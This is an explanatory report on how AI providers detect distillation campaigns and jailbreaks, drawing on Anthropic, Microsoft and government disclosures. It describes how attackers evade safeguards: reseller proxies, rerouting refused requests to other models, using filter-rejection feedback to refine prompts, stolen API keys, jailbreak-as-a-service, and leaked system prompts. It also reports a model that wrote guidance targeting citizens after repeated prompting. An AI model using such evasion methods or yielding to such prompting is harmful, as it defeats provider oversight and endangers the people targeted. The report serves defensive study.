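A provider can strengthen the evidence that suspect accounts are linked by secretly delaying the end of randomly chosen answers by 150 milliseconds. If the same worker then moves to another account, its next request starts late as well. Because the provider made the random choices, it can calculate exactly how likely the pattern would be by chance. In Khilar's tests, this method linked separate halves of several simulated campaigns at the strongest significance level the calculation allowed. It produced no links at the 1% level among 50 groups of ordinary users, but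 it did link the honest company's accounts.

Khilar recorded 68 predictions before running the experiments, and 52 held. Attackers who know about the timing tests can avoid them, but doing so slows the campaign by an amount that depends on the provider's limits. The best evasion kept about 98% of the campaign's speed when each account had a generous quota, and 55 to 61% when quotas were tight and there were few workers. Khilar also proves that some campaigns have exactly the same timing as honest batch jobs, so the limit on detecting look-alike groups from their queries applies to timing as well.

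## Extraction campaigns found on live services

Providers investigating real extraction campaigns can examine not only queries and timing but also payment records, network addresses, reports from other firms and sometimes code that the attackers wrote with the provider's own model. Anthropic has used such evidence to name the companies it holds responsible, which a detector limited to anonymous traffic can't do. Outsiders have seen almost none of this evidence.

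### What the providers have disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It counted over 16 million exchanges: more than 13 million by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek. Google disclosed a campaign against Gemini at about the same time. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, puts it at 100,000 queries. OpenAI sent a memo about model extraction to the China committee of the US House of Representatives. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed China-based firms, including the same three.

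The numbers were much larger by the summer. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a letter that Anthropic sent to two senior US senators on 10 June. In it, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

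DeepSeek's count rose even faster, to over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July. At that rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total about every four hours. Some of the rise may be due to better detection. The July figure probably also includes requests that DeepSeek relayed for its own customers, a practice that Anthropic had not described in February.

These totals give little indication of how busy each account was, so the table divides Anthropic's figures, and those in the June letter, by the number of accounts and days.

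| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | up to about 860 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

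Moonshot's accounts averaged about 39 requests a week each, close to the roughly 33 that each colluding account sent in Khilar's simulations. A limit on requests per account would not have stopped the campaign. The averages are rough because they assume that every account was active for the whole period. Providers close accounts and operators replace them, so an account probably sent more requests a week than its average while it was active.

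### How reseller proxies hide the buyer

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, but reseller proxies supply it anyway. The operator of a proxy opens thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and forwards customers' requests through them. The accounts are spread across Anthropic's own API and outside cloud platforms, so closing any one of them barely interrupts the service. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

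The provider sees the proxy's accounts, addresses and payment cards, but may see nothing of the buyer's. Investigators can therefore link hundreds of accounts correctly without learning who is using them or why. Anthropic traced one account that shared login addresses with a banned account farm, and found that the account was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them was writing a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. An app studio that used Claude to impersonate people on dating apps also got its access through similar proxies. Treating all proxy traffic as distillation would have misclassified both users.

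AI developers can also run proxies themselves. Anthropic says MiniMax set one up through a shell company with no obvious connection to it, to collect the proxy customers' exchanges with American models. As evidence of that purpose, Anthropic points out that the service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. But people in China can already buy Chinese models directly, so an ordinary reseller might well do the same. Proof that MiniMax owns the company would be much stronger evidence, and Anthropic has not published how it established the ownership.

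### Linking the accounts

Of the three February campaigns, DeepSeek's had the accounts that were in principle easiest to connect, because they shared payment methods and had matching traffic. Anthropic interpreted the pattern as load balancing, which means spreading work over several machines or accounts so that it runs faster and continues if one of them is lost. Honest companies also balance loads, but a company that needs more capacity can usually ask for a higher limit on its existing account. The large number of accounts opened under different names is therefore harder to explain innocently than their synchronised timing.

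Moonshot's hundreds of accounts had fewer details in common. They were of several types and reached Claude by different routes, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Searching for similar accounts works best when an operator has set them all up the same way.

Alibaba's operators did more to hide the usual network, identity and payment links between accounts. Anthropic says they used two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. They connected through residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections, and registered with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. But Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, so a provider that found it in one account could search for it in all the others.

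When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Unrelated customers would have had no reason to become busier just then, so the move is good evidence that the same organisation was using both pools. It is weaker evidence that one operator owned both, because a customer of two competing proxies would do the same. Anthropic also found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in some of these accounts, which suggests a shared commercial service.

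### Telling training data from ordinary work

None of these links shows what the answers were for. The clearest clues came from requests that are useful mainly to someone training a model.

Anthropic describes three such patterns in DeepSeek's traffic. In one, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria. Developers use grades like these in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This is fairly weak evidence, because grading also has routine uses. In another, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished response and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. Customers who already have the answer seldom need this, but it is valuable for teaching a model to reason. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic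 thinks these were probably for training DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. If so, the requests suggest who sent them as well as why, since few developers outside China would need such data.

Requests for Claude's full reasoning became stronger evidence of extraction once Claude began showing users only a summary. The summary is enough for most users, so repeated attempts to get the full version need another explanation. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. A distiller would therefore have good reason to want the full text. Security researchers also try to extract hidden reasoning, but they have little need for hundreds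 of thousands of examples.

MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, which also suggests its purpose. A company with a working product often tests a new model before relying on it, while a company collecting training data benefits from switching to the best source immediately. This evidence is not conclusive, because enthusiastic programmers switch quickly too. Unusually, Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could compare the subjects and timing of the requests with the later launch instead of searching old logs for traffic that seemed to fit.

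Some of the evidence of purpose was direct. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and to score and filter training data. Alibaba used Claude to help build the systems in which it trains its own models. From requests like these, a provider can learn how its answers are used after they leave its servers, which it cannot learn from the extraction queries alone.

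Anthropic's theory about Xiaomi relies more on timing. Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and then extended it, and most of its requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have intended the trial to attract developers whose conversations it could use for distillation. But companies often use free trials to win customers, and Xiaomi could have decided to use the conversations later. The timing fits both explanations about equally well, so it does little to show what Xiaomi intended when it launched the trial. Anthropic had more direct evidence of whether Xiaomi sent the conversations to Claude, because it had the requests themselves.

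### Naming the company

Anthropic's strongest published evidence of who ran the campaigns comes from request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request, which pointed to individual staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic hasn't said which details matched, and the strength of the evidence depends on them. A unique username that also appears on someone's public profile would be far more convincing than a matching city or job title.

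Metadata that identifies an employee doesn't prove that the employer was the operator, since a researcher might buy access from a proxy for private use. Private use is hard to believe as an explanation for millions of exchanges over hundreds of accounts, but the metadata may have appeared in only some of those accounts. In that case, the attribution of the remaining exchanges depends on how well Anthropic linked the accounts. If a proxy also used the same accounts for other customers, Anthropic could be right that Moonshot was responsible for a campaign and still attribute too many exchanges to it.

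Reports from other companies supported some of the February attributions. They are most useful if those companies reached their conclusions independently. Providers share technical indicators, and a partner that searches for an address on Anthropic's list will tend to confirm that the address is active but add little evidence about who is using it.

By September, Anthropic was reporting that Zhipu had first tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and had given up because of the safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American lab, specifically because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Traffic patterns can show the switch but not the reason for it, so Anthropic probably saw something the employees had written, perhaps in their requests to Claude. If so,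 that is much better evidence than a coincidence of dates, although outsiders can't read it.

The June letter is more cautious in referring to operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and Qwen, which could cover employees, contractors or a partner company. AsiaOne reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

### Requests relayed from real users

Campaigns that relay real users' requests should be the hardest to find, because the requests are genuine. Anthropic describes three companies doing this in somewhat different ways.

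Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over one ten-day period, mostly to the larger Opus models. Most of the accounts it used appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. The customers received Claude's answers under the name Kimi, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified certain outside coding tools, then relayed some of those users' requests to Claude. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, saved the conversations and sent them to Claude afterwards.

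Anthropic doesn't explain in its report how it first noticed the relays. The requests may have helped, since a customer who believes they are talking to Kimi may address the model by that name. Xiaomi's saved conversations would have looked different from live ones because they already contained another model's answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek had to send Claude further requests to recover the reasoning behind the saved exchanges, and these requests were much less natural than the customers' questions. A monitor that missed the relay could therefore still detect the company's later requests.

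This extraction step or a link between accounts could expose a relay despite the limit Khilar proved for look-alike queries. A company that wanted only Claude's visible answers could skip the extraction step and leave fewer traces. No one can tell from Anthropic's published cases how many such relays it has missed.

Anthropic doesn't say in its report how it learned about DeepSeek's process for selecting users, which ran on DeepSeek's servers before any request reached Claude. Anthropic might have inferred the process from the kinds of requests that arrived, or it might have seen the code because someone used Claude to work on it. Seeing the code would be nearly conclusive, but an inference from the requests could be wrong about how DeepSeek chose its users.

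### The indicators in the government advisory

On 8 September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A on distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the US government's most detailed public account of the practice. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists the models each company targeted and describes how the companies disguised their requests.

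Anthropic's September report names five of the same six companies and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap is weaker confirmation than two independent reports would be, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and may have supplied some of the evidence behind the advisory. The advisory also names StepFun, which Anthropic's report doesn't, suggesting that the agencies had other sources too.

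The advisory lists several indicators for providers to look for in their own records. Four concern how customers use their accounts, and all four have ordinary explanations.

| Indicator in the advisory | How a campaign could produce it | How an honest customer could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock | Software sends queries day and night | A company runs overnight jobs or has offices in several time zones |
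| An odd ratio of subscriptions to usage | An operator buys many subscriptions and pools them | A company buys subscriptions for staff who hardly use them |
| New subscriptions at maximum use at once | Replacement accounts take over work already in progress | A programmer reaches the limit on one plan and buys another |
| A shared account seen from many addresses | Many machines or customers use one login | A team shares a login or connects through changing networks |

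These four indicators detect pooled or resold access better than they detect distillation. A proxy that served only students and programmers could show all of them. Once a provider knows that a group of accounts belongs to a proxy, the indicators do little to distinguish a distiller from the proxy's other customers, so the content of the requests becomes more important.

Maximum use from the start and all-night activity tend to occur together, because software that takes over a new subscription and runs it at full capacity produces both. The two indicators are therefore not independent clues.

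The campaigns also differ in how easy they would be to detect. Alibaba's accounts averaged up to about 860 exchanges each on the busiest day, so many of them would probably have stood out for heavy use. Moonshot's relay averaged about six requests per account per day, which is unlikely to reach any subscription's limit. A provider using account records would need to detect it from how the accounts were opened, paid for or connected.

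### China's reply and the question of government awareness

On 9 September, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, and said some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. It accused the United States of double standards and of trying to protect a monopoly in computing power and data. It said it was willing to discuss AI risks with the United States, but would take countermeasures if the US government used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

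The ministry is right that distillation is common, and American providers agree. Anthropic objects to the methods, which it says included false identities, stolen cards and secret relays. The ministry's comparison with American companies is incomplete, because it concerns Chinese models that their developers had released openly. In Xinhua's report, the ministry rejects the accusations as a whole but doesn't discuss the fraudulent accounts or offer another explanation for them.

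Its legal objection has more support. The Institute for Law & AI argues that distillation as the American labs describe it is very unlikely to support a successful trade-secret claim under current US law, and warns against treating every breach of a provider's terms as theft. In its view, the more serious legal question is whether the companies used false identities or other means to get around access limits, which could support civil or criminal claims. A provider preparing a legal case may therefore find evidence of how someone opened and paid for an account more useful than proof that they trained a model on the answers.

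The agencies also say in the advisory that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government aware[ness]", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). This is an inference without published evidence. The agencies may have intelligence that they can't release, but readers can't judge it.

According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the advisory treats the size of the effort since 2024 as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Scale is weak evidence for that, because competing companies would have a strong commercial reason to distil the best available models even if no official knew. An instruction from a ministry, or a state body paying for proxy access, would be much stronger evidence of government involvement.

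Some of Anthropic's findings weakly suggest that Chinese officials did not know about the relays. Moonshot's relay sent Claude surveillance data from a user whom Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, and DeepSeek's relay sent work on a police case-management system. Officials who knew about the relays would have had good reason to keep such material away from an American company. But one part of a government may not know what another knows, and officials could know about distillation in general without knowing that companies were forwarding their customers' requests.

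### What outsiders cannot check

Nearly all the published evidence comes from the companies that say they were attacked. Anthropic has released counts, descriptions and conclusions, but not the request logs, payment records or matching metadata that would let someone else repeat the analysis. It has good reasons to withhold much of this, since the records contain customers' private data and publishing them would help attackers learn what to hide. Outsiders still have to decide how far to trust Anthropic when it says it has high confidence in who ran the campaigns.

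Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the accused companies, and in its February post it argues that distillation makes Chinese labs look more innovative than they are and that the campaigns strengthen the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips. But distillers pay for at least some of their access, and Xu reports that Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of their traffic. The lost revenue makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the problem, though it doesn't show that each attribution is correct.

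Repeated accusations aren't proof either. Anthropic and OpenAI had already blamed Chinese companies when the White House accused China of industrial-scale campaigns in April, and officials may have relied on what the two companies had told them. The claims would be easier to assess if an independent investigator could examine two providers' records separately and see whether they pointed to the same operators. Testing the finished models may also help, although a resemblance alone can't show which accounts collected the data.

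The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a rival gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter post on the February disclosure, treats the size of the performance benefit as the central question. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Large benefits are therefore possible, but the accused companies may have discarded much of the data or already had the skills they were trying to copy. The counts also mix different uses. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and most of them were for cleaning up outputs Zhipu had already collected.

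The same caution applies to reports that defences are working. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, says early evidence suggests that new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. A company could therefore lose most of its access to Claude's reasoning and still collect many ordinary answers.

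According to Xu, Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began, and its classifier for extraction attempts has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Even at a rate that low, many alarms could be false if attempts are rare. If the rate is exactly 0.1% and the classifier catches 90% of attempts, about 90% of its alarms are correct when one request in a hundred is an attempt, but slightly fewer than half are correct when the figure is one in a thousand.

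Another weakness of the reported reduction is that Anthropic can only measure extraction it recognises. If a distiller moved to a proxy Anthropic hadn't found, or started buying other people's transcripts, its traffic would disappear from the count and the defences would appear to have stopped the extraction.

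## Jailbreaks in circulation: provider records, criminal forums and abuse reports

Counting requests does little to find jailbreaks, because a person with a working jailbreak may need only one answer, while a company distilling a model needs a great many. Providers look at how their safeguards respond to particular requests, and at whether the same requests start to appear in other people's accounts. They also get more help from outsiders with jailbreaks than with extraction, because people who find jailbreaks often boast about them, sell them or publish what they made with them.

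### One user's success and a spreading technique

When a single person gets past a safeguard, the traces are usually confined to one account. Anthropic describes a user in China who asked Claude for help with a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for state control. The exchange exposed a weakness in the safeguards but did not show that anyone else knew how to exploit it.

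The best sign that a technique has spread is the same unusual wording in otherwise unrelated accounts. Exact wording matters more than a shared idea, since two people can easily think of the same approach but are unlikely to phrase it in the same forty words. For example, Anthropic found two Iranian surveillance units that shared no code or staff but separately made similar requests to Claude, because both were struggling with the same government case-management system.

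The accounts also have to belong to different people. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to run a single script that wrote fake news, so a search for the script's wording would seem to find 29 users. Stolen keys are even more misleading, because the attacker's requests are mixed with those of the keys' owners. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and switched between them, so any prompt the attacker reused would have appeared in the traffic of several unrelated customers. A provider needs to look for links between accounts before it counts them.

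Refusals help distinguish the person who found a jailbreak from the people who received it. Suppose one account gets 400 refusals and three harmful answers while its owner searches for a working jailbreak. The owner posts it, and over the next week 50 other accounts together get 150 harmful answers and only ten refusals. A provider that tracked only refusals would see them fall from 400 to ten and might think the attack had stopped.

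To find harmful answers with no matching refusals, a provider has to check conversations again after its first safeguard has let them through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that some of Claude Fable 5's defences work this way, by analysing patterns of misuse after the event. The second check can be slower and more thorough because no customer is waiting for it.

A sudden rise in classifier flags may mean that a jailbreak has become public or that the provider has changed the classifier. Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks a reported bypass but also flags more harmless coding and debugging, so a jump in flags that week would be weak evidence of a new attack. An analyst could rule out the new classifier as the cause by running one version over stored requests from before and after that date. Many flags would still concern innocent requests,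 because Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block even requests that are probably harmless. A dozen flags on requests with the same odd wording would be better evidence of a jailbreak than a hundred unrelated flags.

The logs occasionally show someone preparing to share a technique. A local Chinese state security office used Claude to produce daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual on the method for the rest of the office that included a ready-made prompt. The manual is direct evidence that the office meant to spread the prompt, and it gives Anthropic exact wording to search for. Anthropic would need to find that wording in other accounts to know whether colleagues used it.

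### From a first clue to a ban

Anthropic divides the work of its Threat Intelligence team into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A case that began in May 2026 shows how the steps work together.

A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research to alter how well chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic kept investigating after the block because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed their work at a military institute.

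Anthropic traced the request to the platform for life scientists that hid its customers' conversations behind a zero-data-retention service. Dozens of researchers used the platform from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic couldn't read the customers' conversations, but the platform's developers had also used Claude through other accounts to write their software. In those conversations, they discussed customers who disliked Claude's refusals, and they built a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model.

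Anthropic tied the research to particular institutions but has not publicly named them, because the scientists may not have intended harm. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified the affected AI companies and government authorities. It also used the findings to improve its safeguards.

The operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would normally refuse still reached Claude. These changes would reduce the number of blocked biology requests in Anthropic's logs, even though the chikungunya research continued. A provider that sees such a drop has to consider that its users may have found a jailbreak, lost interest or moved to another company.

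Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in its September report. OpenAI shared information about repeat offenders on its own platform, which led Anthropic to an account that wrote political posts in batches of 50 and made them look like spontaneous comments by ordinary Kenyans. A provider that bans a user may therefore have information that another provider needs to detect abuse.

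The second tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The tip led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking operator who produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The project also confirmed the identities of the people involved, so the tip and the identifications came from the same source. But Anthropic also had its own evidence, including staff contracts the operator wrote with Claude.

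Anthropic chose all nine operations because they were notable, so two in nine is not an estimate of how often tips matter.

### Searching stored conversations

Staff can't read millions of conversations, and customers wouldn't want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes one alternative, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. The system turns the summaries into embeddings, as the extraction monitors do with queries, and groups similar ones together. Another model labels the groups, and analysts see only those above a minimum size. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that wrote search-engine spam from similar prompts, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

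Clustering can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to look for. It is less suited to detecting a jailbreak in its first days, because the jailbreak's few users may fall below the minimum cluster size and a summary may omit the odd wording that identifies the technique.

Once a provider has a copy of a jailbreak prompt, it can search its records for it. An exact search finds people who pasted the prompt unchanged. A search by embedding can also find edited versions, but it brings in more innocent conversations. From the results, the provider can estimate when the prompt began to spread and see what answers the model gave to people who used it.

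A broad search will mostly find harmless activity. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions in adversary countries and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. Investigators still had to judge which projects belonged in each group.

A provider can search past conversations only if it has kept them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, even for organisations that had previously used Claude with no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and that espionage or extortion campaigns may be recognisable only when a classifier examines many requests together. Its *Statement on the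 US government directive to suspend access* adds that retention allows the company to "research and mitigate jailbreaks".

Anthropic tries to limit the loss of privacy. By default, none of its employees can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

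Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them, needs them for a safety investigation or is legally required to keep them. Because a good jailbreak avoids being flagged, the conversations that would be most useful in a later search are among the least likely to be kept.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the policy also led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their own use of the models, and that banks, law firms and healthcare providers had trouble reconciling it with their privacy obligations. Anthropic dropped the policy less than three months after the launch.

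The replacement stores the records in the customer's own cloud account. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and the customer's staff can review any flags themselves. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn and let eligible customers use Fable with no retention until it was ready. In August, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without retention.

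During that period, Anthropic can't search back through those customers' conversations. Large banks and manufacturers probably aren't looking for jailbreaks, but someone who steals their keys might be, and Anthropic says stolen business credentials are hard to detect without monitoring. Customer-held records also make it harder for people to notice that a prompt is spreading, because a bank's reviewers see only the bank's flags. Only the automated systems would be able to recognise the same wording at two companies.

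### Storm-2139: stolen keys and forbidden images

In 2024, Microsoft investigated a network it calls Storm-2139, in a case that combined stolen access with attempts to get past safeguards. The most detailed account is Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a filing in a US civil lawsuit, so the details that follow are one side's allegations.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited images through its Azure OpenAI Service, which provides access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft investigated and found that the keys had been stolen from multiple customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. When several unrelated businesses appear to start making prohibited images, the customers themselves are much less likely to be responsible.

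A provider can ask a customer whether its key was stolen. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it normally emails the account's owner, who usually gets a chance to explain. A company that doesn't recognise the images or the connections they came from has probably lost control of its key. It could also be lying, but an innocent company can often support its answer with its own records.

Harmful images with no matching refusals can be a sign of a jailbreak, but Microsoft lets some approved customers loosen their filters. An investigator would have to check the filter settings for each stolen key before concluding that someone had bypassed the safeguards.

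Microsoft traced the activity to two pieces of software. One was a simple page where users could request images without writing code. The other was a reverse proxy, a server that passed their requests to Microsoft with a valid customer key. The software also showed users when a filter had rejected their prompt, which Microsoft says helped them work out how to avoid its safeguards. Their failed attempts would have appeared in Microsoft's logs as the usual series of refusals, but under the names of innocent customers.

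ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, a news story about the original complaint, reports that the operators resold access to the service with detailed instructions. It also reports that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites. In the later filing, however, Microsoft says it doesn't know exactly how they obtained all the keys.

When Microsoft sued in December 2024, it identified the ten defendants only by number. It seized a website the group relied on and kept investigating. By late February it had named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam. Microsoft says they provided the tools or stolen access. It described seven other defendants, still unnamed, as users. Four of the seven had made harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. The other three had used the stolen access but did not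 appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules.

A search for jailbreaks would have missed those three users, because they didn't need one. Stolen keys and jailbreaks also need different remedies. Cancelling the keys would cut off everyone who relied on them, but any method the group had found for avoiding the filters would still work for someone with a legitimate account.

Microsoft's logs covered only part of the group's activity. According to the filing, the service stores prompts and images for up to 30 days, and stores none for customers approved to turn off abuse monitoring. If the same policy applied in 2024, a search that began in late July could have found prompts and images only from late June onward. The group's proxy kept its own log of prompts and copies of the images, so its server could have held an older and more complete record than Microsoft's.

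### How long prompts stay in circulation

Jailbreak prompts can remain available for much longer than 30 days. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 of them from forums, chat groups, websites and public datasets over the year to December 2023. They found 131 communities of related prompts, and 28 user accounts that kept refining prompts for more than 100 days. Over the year, people increasingly shared prompts on websites that collect them rather than in general online communities.

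Shen and colleagues also tested the prompts, and five of them succeeded about 95% of the time on the study's versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, which is good evidence that public prompts can keep working for months. The results don't show how many people used the prompts, because a prompt can stay online without anyone copying it. The success rates also apply to models that are now several generations old.

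More recent evidence comes largely from security companies, which follow criminal forums but often can't test what they find there. Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* (2025) describes research by one of them, Cato Networks, on criminal tools built on the models Grok and Mixtral. The Grok tool adds its own instructions to requests before sending them to Grok, so Grok's provider could search its logs for those instructions. Mixtral is open-weight, so criminals can use it without any provider having a record.

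### Trim: from a tutorial to a product

Cato Networks also documented a technique that became a product. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, follows a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim, who first posted a detailed tutorial on getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus. Maor dates the post to 13 March 2026, but Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, a news report on the same research, dates it to 31 March. The later date fits better with Maor's statement that Trim returned nearly three months later, on 21 June.

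In March, Trim had nothing to sell and claimed to be building a reputation. By June, Trim was advertising an automated service that scans websites for security weaknesses. Trim said that Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the most serious weaknesses and another company's model wrote part of the report, and offered the service free to the first fifty testers.

The posts are good evidence that Trim tried to spread a jailbreak and then make money from it, but much weaker evidence that the jailbreak worked well. Trim claimed a 90% success rate for one method, but a person who wants customers has a reason to exaggerate. The tutorial also recommended other models for when Claude kept refusing, so Trim didn't expect the methods to work every time.

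Another forum user replied with technical details and confirmed the methods, which is more persuasive than simple praise because a detailed reply is harder to fake. It would be stronger evidence if Maor had been able to show that the user had no connection to Trim, since friends and second accounts can write convincing replies.

A working product wouldn't prove that the jailbreak worked either, because Trim combined the AI models with fourteen conventional scanning tools that could find many weaknesses without Claude's help. A customer who received an impressive report couldn't easily tell how much of it depended on a jailbreak. Anthropic could find out by locating the service's requests in its logs and checking Claude's answers.

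Those requests may be easier to find than requests from the tutorial's readers. People who follow a tutorial put the prompts in their own words, whereas a product is likely to send the same hidden instructions each time. Counting the people involved would be harder. Trim could serve every customer through a few keys, so the number of keys could understate the number of people, whereas in Bangladesh one person was behind 29 accounts.

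Trim also said that the service used a modified version of a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Maor considers this a serious escalation because attackers who know the exact rules can design requests to get around them. Anthropic, however, publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat revealing one as a cybersecurity risk. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek, a news site, that separate classifiers enforce the strongest protections.

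If Anthropic is right, the leaked prompt would be little help against those classifiers. It might still help an attacker get past the model's own refusals. The service sent the modified prompt to Opus 4.8, so its use there isn't evidence that anyone had jailbroken Fable 5.

### Claims that nobody has tested

Claims of a successful jailbreak can appear almost as soon as a model is released. The security company ZeroFox's bulletin *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* describes a forum user who claimed to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt one day after the model's release. Anyone can post such a claim without having done the work, though the speed alone doesn't make it false. Sophos' *AI in the underground* lists tools that criminals advertised as using AI, but notes that its researchers had not validated what the tools could do.

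The people making a claim may also be mistaken about which model they used. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that researchers at Okta, an identity-security company, found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models. Anthropic found that one group selling cheap access to Claude secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. A customer of that service could have sincerely reported a jailbreak of Claude after jailbreaking the other model.

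Legitimate researchers face the different problem of agreeing on what counts as a jailbreak. When an AI researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method had only got the model to continue after a refusal. In Anthropic's view, a true jailbreak would also have to defeat the separate classifiers and give meaningful help with something dangerous. Anthropic has an interest in a narrow definition, but the distinction is real, and an outsider with the prompts could test which safeguards they defeat.

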